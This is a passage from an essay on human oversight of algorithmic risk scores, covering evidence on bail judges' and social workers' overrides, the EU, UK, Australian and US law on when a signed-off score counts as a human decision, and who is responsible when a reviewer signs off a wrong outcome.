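The evidence from American courts is much less favourable to overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges, who could override it for any reason, did so in 18 per cent of cases. They released more than half of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

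The researchers looked at how often released defendants missed a court date or were arrested for a new crime. Because judges who release more people also release riskier ones, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 83 who had the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 83 would be people the judge had kept in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. The conclusions depend heavily on these estimates. Without them, the data are compatible with anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm, but the results held up under several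 methods of estimation.

On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose their overrides. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent beat it. The published version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same split.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money when they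 set bail.

Pressure to follow the algorithm doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. These judges were under pressure to look tough, so their behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a binding score, which would also require them to follow recommendations to release people.

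Doctors' departures from guidelines are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that differences in how much patients benefited did not justify most departures. They also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

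In Virginia, apparently poor prediction was partly a disagreement about aims. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using a risk score to identify non-violent offenders who could avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. So the score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one.

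Reoffending did not clearly fall after Virginia adopted the score. One reason is that judges were lenient with young offenders, who tend to have high scores because age is among the best predictors of crime. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Young offenders' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders' after the adoption. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that this increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

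In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the risk score would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. A state could reasonably prefer either result. Comparing how well the score and the judges predict reoffending can't settle the choice, because the judges were deliberately giving up some accuracy to be lenient with young people.

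### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations.

People using AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as with an advisory score.

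The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone beat people, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
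| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected the results.

Results varied widely around these averages, and many of the experiments used students or online workers on artificial tasks. The averages also cover only the outcomes the experimenters measured. If a social worker rejects a score because an investigation would be cruel to a grieving family, an experiment that measures only accuracy might count that decision as a mistake.

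A more recent review of AI in the courts, *Man and machine* (2026), describes the same pattern in an experiment by Green and Chen. People who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm.

### Why Colorado looks better than the courts

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers compared. The randomised comparison in Colorado was between social workers with a score and social workers without one. The bail study compared judges who had seen the algorithm's recommendation with the algorithm alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually decide better with advice than without it, but usually worse than whichever is better alone, the person or the algorithm. Both results could therefore hold in the same agency, and the bail judges may well have decided better than they would have without the algorithm.

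This can't explain the result in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac also compared decisions with and without a score and found no clear benefit. The difference in aims probably matters more there, because judges were weighing how much punishment an offender deserved, while the researchers measured reoffending. In Colorado, the researchers measured harm to children, which the social workers were trying to prevent.

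The bail algorithm also had an easier test than the Colorado score. It predicted missed court dates and new arrests, and the researchers judged it by those same outcomes. These were also the only outcomes the judges were legally supposed to consider. The Colorado score predicted removals from home, but the researchers judged it by hospital visits. A social worker could therefore improve on it by noticing danger that was unlikely to lead to a removal.

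Colorado's teams also had better information. They heard the full allegation and knew that the score didn't use it. The bail judges had a written report with some facts that the algorithm didn't use, but they usually decided from that report before speaking to the defendant at a hearing, which typically lasted under five minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that agencies might benefit from keeping some information out of a score so that workers can contribute something it lacks. That makes sense if workers will have the final say, but it would make a binding score worse.

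The format may also have mattered. Colorado's teams saw a number with no recommendation attached. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the prediction itself. The results are consistent with a recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because the judge can point to it if the defendant reoffends. A team that sees only a number has no recommendation to resist and less reason to defer to the score.

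Finally, the Colorado workers decided in groups and had to agree unanimously, whereas each bail judge decided alone. A colleague who asks why someone wants to ignore a high score may stop a bad override. Grimon and Mills found that fairness improved more on some measures when the teams were bigger. But they couldn't tell whether bigger teams also protected children better, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

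### Choosing who may override, and for what reasons

A tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, but a court that wanted to compromise by letting only the best practitioners override it would have trouble identifying them. The judges in the study heard about 610 cases each on average, and the estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A child protection agency whose staff leave after a year or two would have even less evidence about each worker.

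An agency could instead divide the work in advance, giving the score the cases it handles better and leaving the rest to people. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that split a task this way. In those experiments, people and AI together did better on average than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The score could also be binding unless the practitioner can point to a wrong record or a relevant fact that the score doesn't use. The practitioner could then override it because the grandmother moved in last week, but not because of a general feeling that 17 is too high. This rule would remove some bad overrides, but not all. An out-of-state address was also a fact that the bail algorithm didn't use, and the judges who relied on the address made worse decisions. The agency would have to record the reason for each override, follow up what happened,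 and tell its staff which reasons had proved good.

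## When does the law count a signed-off score as a human decision?

When a practitioner follows a score, the law sometimes doesn't treat her as having made a decision. Helen, a hypothetical benefits official, signed 400 decisions last year and followed the score in every one. She may have read each file and agreed, signed without reading, or had no power to change the result. A claimant's rights can depend on which of these is true.

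### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts any decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on her, such as the refusal of a benefit. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with her requires it, if a law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. Helen's office would probably have to rely on a law that authorises the decision.

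The answer depends on whether the decision is "solely" automated. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the EU's data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Under those guidelines, Helen's decisions are still automated if she signs without reading, but they are human decisions if she reads each file and is free to depart from the score, even though she has agreed with it 400 times in a row.

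A regulator has an easier case when nobody signs off on the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million because its software had blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that no human took part in those decisions. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate, said it would appeal, and said it had ended the practices by 2022. To bring a similar case against Helen's office, a regulator would have to prove that an official who signed every decision wasn't really reviewing them.

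### SCHUFA and the score that is itself a decision

The EU's highest court has avoided that problem in some cases by examining the score instead of the human sign-off. In one case, a bank refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but kept the weights secret. It also said that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

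In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the defence that only the bank using a score makes a decision. The referring German court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. They were worried that the law would otherwise have a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

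Bamboo Health says much the same about its NarxCare opioid scores. If a company sold such a score in the EU and pharmacists nearly always turned away patients who scored above a certain number, that statement might not protect the company. A court would first have to decide whether a ruling about loan contracts extends to medicines.

It is less clear what the ruling means for an agency that calculates its own scores. The judges stressed that the case involved three parties. A county that both produces and uses a score can explain it, so the gap that worried the judges doesn't arise. A court might then look only at whether the final decision was automated.

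The judges also didn't say how often people must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. Allegheny County investigated 71 per cent of its highest-risk referrals, well short of the "almost all" found for German banks. Polish counsellors changed the computer's profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, which is much closer to that finding.

But those figures, like the evidence about the banks, are agreement rates, which can't prove the influence that "draws strongly" describes. This made no difference in SCHUFA, because the judges took the German court's finding as given. A company contesting a similar finding, however, could ask for evidence of what its customers would have decided without the score.

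If the score counts as a decision, its producer needs one of the Article 22 exceptions and must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. According to Rijo, the same court held in February 2025 that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

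### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A risk score is a clear example.

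The regulator has proposed more detailed criteria in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when she can still change it
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

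She should do this for every decision, because spot checks would leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what she did.

Helen fails the last criterion if she signs without reading, and the second if she can't change the result. Typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. Under these criteria, the funding level in Australian aged care would not count as a human decision, even though an assessor fills in the questionnaire and a delegate confirms her answers, because neither can change the level the algorithm calculates from those answers.

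The training criterion gives odder results. Hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores by reading the family's file, although they knew little about the tool. In the UK, this lack of knowledge would count against them, while a colleague who had passed a course on the model but only skimmed the file would meet the criterion. The ICO says its list is not exhaustive and doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

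The guidance on automated decisions was apparently still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation on it closed in May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists it as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in a given type of case. They could use this power to require more of reviewers or to accept a signature alone.

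Parliament wrote a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. Under that test, a decision Helen signed off without opening a file would not count as entirely automated, as long as she was free to refuse to sign.

Failing the ordinary test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that UK law has shifted from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Most organisations may now automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for human intervention. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data, which many scores in social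 work and medicine use. An automated decision based on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or law.

A claimant may therefore be better off if the law treats Helen's decision as automated, because the claimant then has a right to contest it and to have a human look at it. If Helen's signature makes it a human decision, those particular rights don't apply, so her office has a reason to insist that she is meaningfully involved even when she isn't. The ICO reports in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

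### A decision may need a mental process

An Australian tax dispute raised the more basic question of whether a decision can exist if nobody has thought about the matter. Mr Pintarich owed A$821,762.75 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest. A tax officer used a computer template to send him a letter saying that the office had accepted a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including the estimated interest, so the letter appeared to cancel nearly all of the interest. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the officer couldn't edit the template's text or its interest calculation.

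The tax office later refused to cancel all the interest, and Pintarich argued that it had already decided to do so. He lost in the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Two of the three judges held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The letter did not meet this test because nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. Justice Kerr dissented, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

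If a court applied this reasoning to Helen, it might find that she made no decision when she signed without reading. That may not help a claimant whom she refused, because there might then be no "decision" for a court to review under the main federal statute on judicial review. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, calls for a more flexible and modern reading of "decision", partly for this reason. Pintarich lost because the tax office had not thought about a letter that favoured him, and an agency could use the same argument to withdraw any favourable result that its staff had signed unread.

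The case only partly matches a risk score. The officer meant to arrange a payment and sent a letter that said more than he intended, whereas Helen intends to refuse the benefit, even if she doesn't know why. Parliament can also avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's result counts as an official's decision, as Australian social security law does.

A new Australian rule will apply whether a person or a computer program makes the decision. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies that they use a program to make a significant decision or to inform one, if the program is closely enough connected with it. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) notes that this can include a program that is a key factor in a human's decision. An agency can't avoid this duty by having Helen sign,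 but the disclosure won't help a claimant very much.

### An official may not give up her discretion

Courts in common-law countries, such as the UK and Australia, have an older rule against "fettering" a discretion. If a law gives an official a choice, she has to exercise it and may not bind herself in advance to a fixed policy. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a government department refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that the department could have a policy, even one as precise as a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

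A score with a threshold is a policy of this kind. Helen may follow it 400 times if she reads what claimants send her and would depart from it for a good reason. A court could set her decisions aside if she never reads what they send, or if her manager forbids overrides, as some local managers did in Poland.

This rule protects claimants only where the law gives the official a choice. On the department's reading of the law, Australia's aged care delegates have no discretion over the funding level, so they have none to give up. A claimant can therefore have a stronger case against an advisory score that staff always follow than against a binding score that the law authorises. An agency that makes a score binding without that authority is in the weakest position, because it has removed a choice that Parliament gave its officials.

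A claimant would have difficulty proving the case. Helen's 400 agreements don't show whether she would have listened, because perhaps nobody told her anything that called for a different answer. The claimant's lawyer would want to know how long Helen spent on each file, what her manager told her about overrides, and whether her office set targets for them.

### Laws that require a human

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for human oversight in advance, rather than a test to apply afterwards for whether a human decided. The conditions apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output.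 Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Helen's 400 signatures alone would not breach these rules, but her office would be in breach if it had never trained her or had told her not to override the scores. Someone with training, authority and support can still sign without reading, and the Act does much less to prevent that than to make oversight possible.

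None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

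California went further for health insurance and specified who must decide. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Other staff may approve requests. Like Allegheny County's high-risk protocol, the law guards against one mistake more than the other, in this case wrongful denial more than wrongful approval. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed laws with similar aims in 2025.

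Under the California law, a licensed clinician must review and decide the case, and must consider the patient's history and individual circumstances, as Brown and Grimm (2025) explain in *Healthcare AI 2025*. A doctor who denied requests in 1.2 seconds each, the reported pace of Cigna's reviewers, would have the right qualification but could hardly have considered any patient's history. The law also lets others choose which cases reach the doctor, and nH Predict may have had its influence at that step. It also might not help patients in Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides many state rules for those plans.

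The table shows how each test would probably apply to Helen. In the last row, she is a licensed clinician who refuses care on behalf of a California insurer.

| | Reads each file and agrees | Could refuse, but signs unread | Can't change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human decision | Automated | Automated |
| UK test | Human, if she is trained | Automated | Automated |
| *Pintarich* | A decision | Perhaps no decision | Unclear |
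| Rule against fettering | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Lawful only if the law makes the score binding |
| California's SB 1120 | Complies | Breach | Breach |

### When an advisory label reduces regulation

In the United States, the presence of a clinician can also determine whether a regulator examines medical software at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that supports or advises a health professional, lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them, and meets conditions on the kind of data it uses. Software that fails any of these conditions can be a device, and its maker may then have to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it.

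The current interpretation is in the FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), released on 6 January. It is more permissive than the 2022 version. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA now more explicitly allows software to offer a single recommendation. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review.

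However, the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to the National Law Review. A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within hours would therefore be less likely to count as reviewable than an estimate of a patient's overdose risk over the next year.

The American exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible, not on what clinicians do with it. Software doesn't become a medical device just because a hospital's doctors accept every recommendation unread. European law, by contrast, would treat such a token review as no review.

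This would matter less if people checked the advice when they could, but few did in the meal experiment, where the screen showed the basis for the advice. The participants were lay people, and physicians reviewing recommendations in their own field might do better. Even so, an exemption that assumes independent review should require some evidence that clinicians carry it out.

The condition has some value because a company that wants the exemption has to reveal something about how its software reaches a recommendation, and a sceptical doctor can use that. But the company also gains by calling its product advisory, because it may then be able to sell it without showing the FDA that it is accurate. Companies gain less from the label under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024. The Act exempts some systems in its high-risk categories that don't materially influence decisions, but not systems that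 profile people, so most risk scores would remain high-risk even if a human always decided.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that any of these rules will work as long as they rely on an individual to catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. The second is that allowing a faulty or controversial tool if a human oversees it therefore makes the tool look safe without fixing it. The agency and the vendor can then blame the human when something goes wrong.

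Green's first claim is empirical, and the evidence is less uniform than his wording suggests. Many experiments and the study of bail judges support him, but evidence from Allegheny County and Colorado suggests that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm when they have information it lacks and time to use it. In comments that Hindi (2025), in *Green*, relays from the Financial Times, Green himself said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

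Under his alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all before adopting one, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Helen's office would have to show, perhaps by planting errors in practice cases, that officials with her workload catch a reasonable share of them, and couldn't just promise that she will sign every decision.

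An obvious reply to Green's objection is that a weak check is better than none. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and Helen corrects five without adding any of her own. That leaves 95 mistakes, so Green seems to be rejecting a slightly useful check because it isn't perfect.

The reply assumes that the office would use the tool anyway. Suppose instead that officials made 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases without the tool, and that lawmakers allowed it only because a human would sign. The weak check has then led to 15 extra mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the office would have adopted the tool without the promise of a check. On average, the check prevents 5*q* mistakes and causes 15(1 − *q*), so it does more good than harm only if *q* is above 75 per cent. A weak check is therefore worth having on a tool that an agency already uses and can't easily withdraw, but much less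 convincing as a reason to buy a new one. If Helen sometimes reverses correct decisions, as real reviewers do, the check may do harm even when the office would use the tool anyway.

Green's approach would delay good tools as well as bad ones. If a tool would reduce mistakes from 80 to 60 per 1,000 cases, an office that spends a year proving that it works makes 20 avoidable mistakes for every 1,000 cases it decides that year. Nobody had to prove that the old method worked either, and Ruth and Daniel may disagree about one family in five. A fair version of the rule would compare the tool and its human check with what officials do now, not with perfection. The Colorado trial made roughly that comparison, and the county could use the score for half of the households while it collected the evidence.

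## Is the practitioner who signs off responsible for the outcome?

When an agency calls the practitioner who signs off "responsible", it may mean any of three things. She may have caused the outcome, meaning it would not have happened if she had acted differently. She may be answerable for it, meaning she has to give the patient or family her reasons if they ask. Or she may be liable, meaning people may blame her, a regulator may discipline her, or a court may award damages for what she did.

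A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused the injury and has to explain what happened, but he isn't to blame if he was driving slowly and couldn't have stopped. Similarly, a hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. A person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known what she was doing or been in a position to find out.

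Suppose that three people each sign off on a wrong result:

- Ruth, the hotline worker, has half an hour for each referral, access to the family's records and the power to reject the score. She screens out a boy whose stepfather later injures him.
- Martin, a doctor who reviews claims for an insurer, can also reject the score, but he has two minutes for each case. He signs a refusal of rehabilitation, and the patient is soon back in hospital.
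- Priya, an aged care delegate in Australia, confirms Edith's level of home support and can't change it. The level is too low, and Edith falls one night when no carer is there.

Ruth meets both conditions, so whether she is to blame depends on how carefully she decided. She is to blame if the records showed three earlier injuries and she never opened them. If she read everything and made a reasonable judgment, she still has to explain it, but she is not to blame, because a sound decision about a small risk will sometimes turn out badly.

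Martin signs off on 240 cases in an eight-hour day. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, he has time for 32 and must sign the other 208 more or less unread. He can reject any score but usually can't know which ones to reject. He can still choose which 32 cases to read, and he is to blame if he reads none. Patients will also take his signature to mean that a doctor considered their case, which he knows is false for most of them. He may deserve more blame for signing cases he hasn't read than for missing any particular mistake.

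Priya may know from the assessor's notes that level 4 is too low, but she can do nothing about it if the answers on the form are right. If she refuses to sign, another delegate will probably sign instead, and Edith will wait longer.

A lack of power doesn't excuse everything, though. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person who could not have done otherwise may still be responsible if the lack of an alternative isn't why she acted. Suppose Priya never reads the forms and would have confirmed level 4 even if she had been free to choose level 6. She deserves criticism for her indifference, although it didn't change the outcome for Edith.

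### The regulators' position

Professional regulators tend to hold practitioners responsible whatever tool they use. Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners in Australia, tells them they remain responsible for safe care and must apply their own judgment to anything an AI system produces. Social Work England's professional standards make social workers accountable for the quality of their practice and for their decisions. According to *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), the National Health Service (NHS) in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that this person may be legally accountable for it.

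Doctors agree less than their regulators do about who is responsible. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41 per cent wanted the manufacturer to share that responsibility.

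The regulators' position suits Ruth, and it spares patients from having to work out whether to ask the hospital, the software company or the data supplier for an explanation. But being accountable in this sense mainly means having to explain the decision, and if Martin did so honestly, he would point to the insurer that gave him 240 cases a day. He still had a duty to raise concerns, because the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, expects this of them when poor systems or resources put patients at risk. If he signed unread cases for a year and told nobody, he can't put all the blame on his employer.

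The principle hardly applies to Priya. A regulator could reasonably ask whether she checked the answers properly, but if it also held her accountable for the funding level, it would be judging her on a choice she never had.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that after an accident with an automated system, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming this person protects the system and takes attention away from the people who designed and ran it.

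One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A filter that had given trouble for weeks clogged, and workers trying to clear it accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on a misleading gauge, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

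Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers who saved money on testing valves, and the regulators who allowed it. She chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so her cases show that blame can shift this way but not how often it does.

Martin would fit Elish's description well if a newspaper reported on his patient and named only him. Ruth wouldn't, because a person doesn't become a crumple zone just by working with a machine. Elish also mentions a case that is harder to classify, though its outcome wasn't known when she wrote. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors didn't charge Uber. Federal investigators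 found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised how Uber managed safety. She had some control and failed to use it, so a court could be right to convict her even if others also deserved blame.

Lawton and colleagues explain why the law may produce the same result in medicine. They call the clinician a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. In England, a harmed patient can sue over the doctor's negligence, and the hospital is "vicariously liable", meaning that it must pay for its employee's wrong, but only if the court first finds the doctor at fault.

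Suing the software company is much harder. The patient has to identify a defect in a system that perhaps nobody fully understands, and prove that it caused the harm. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. A doctor who tries to recover part of the damages from the company faces the same difficulties, and the company may have excluded such claims in its contract. The patient could instead sue the hospital for its own failures, such as poor training, but a claim against the doctor usually needs less evidence. New EU product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from December 2026.

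"Liability" is slightly misleading here, since the doctor's employer normally pays the damages. The doctor bears the finding of fault, the investigation and the distress. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in such incidents can develop depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing, has since used the phrase "liability sink" in a report on the NHS, according to Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns*. The Society has an obvious interest in the question, as does Lawton, a hospital's head of clinical AI who declares himself "a potential liability sink".

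Lawton and colleagues' preferred remedy is to change what the doctor sees. For a patient with diabetes, the system would predict how each treatment would affect his blood tests and his risk of a heart attack, rather than recommend insulin, and the doctor and patient would discuss the options. They argue that clinicians could then accept liability more comfortably, because they would understand the decision and have a real part in it. That seems right for a doctor who has half an hour, as Ruth does, but it would not help Martin, who would have to read several predictions in the same two minutes.

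### Can it be that nobody is responsible?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias worried that if a machine keeps learning while people use it, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do and its operators unable to control it. If it then harms someone, nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

Most of the scores that agencies use are poor examples of a responsibility gap, because they don't change between updates. Comparing a sample of scores with the records would have revealed the long-undetected fault in Allegheny County's tool within days, so whoever was supposed to test the software was responsible for missing it. Similarly, Martin couldn't know which refusals were wrong, but the insurer could have paid another doctor to recheck a few hundred of them.

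Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars. It sets two conditions that a whole system must meet for people to be responsible for what it does. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and her own moral responsibility for it.

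Ruth's hotline probably meets both conditions. If the boy's grandmother moves in, Ruth can take that into account, and she knows the decision is hers. Martin's office fails the tracking condition in the 208 cases he doesn't read, because facts in a patient's notes can't affect a decision if nobody reads the notes. Priya's system fails it whenever the form has no question about an important fact, such as the operation Edith's husband needs.

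It is uncertain whether anyone in Priya's system meets the tracing condition. She doesn't know how the algorithm weighs the answers. Officials in the department are better placed to understand it, but the Ombudsman doubted that even they understood the law behind it.

Neither condition requires a signature on each case. A binding score could meet both if its questions covered the facts that matter and a senior official understood the tool and took responsibility for it. But the conditions are vague. Every score leaves out some facts, and the philosophers don't offer a way to calculate how many it can leave out before people lose control.

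### The people who choose the tool, the threshold and the workload

Managers often meet the conditions for blame better than the person who signs. Whoever gave Martin 240 cases a day controlled his workload and could have predicted that he would read only a few of them. The manager who set the hotline's threshold at 16 didn't know about Ruth's boy, but she knew that some children in danger would score 15.

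That doesn't mean she is to blame for each of those children. With a limited number of investigators, any threshold leaves some families out. She can defend hers if she chose it carefully, just as Ruth can defend a careful decision that turned out badly. The insurer has less of a defence, since it could have hired more doctors or stopped presenting the refusals as medical decisions.

A more practical objection is that people at the top tend to escape responsibility. The manager blames the budget, the finance director blames the vendor, and the vendor points to a contract under which the practitioner makes every decision. Patients may then prefer to have one name on the form. But several people can each be fully to blame for their part. The insurer can be fully to blame for the workload, and Martin fully to blame for reading none of the files when he could have read 32.

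### Are assessors to blame for wrong levels of home care?

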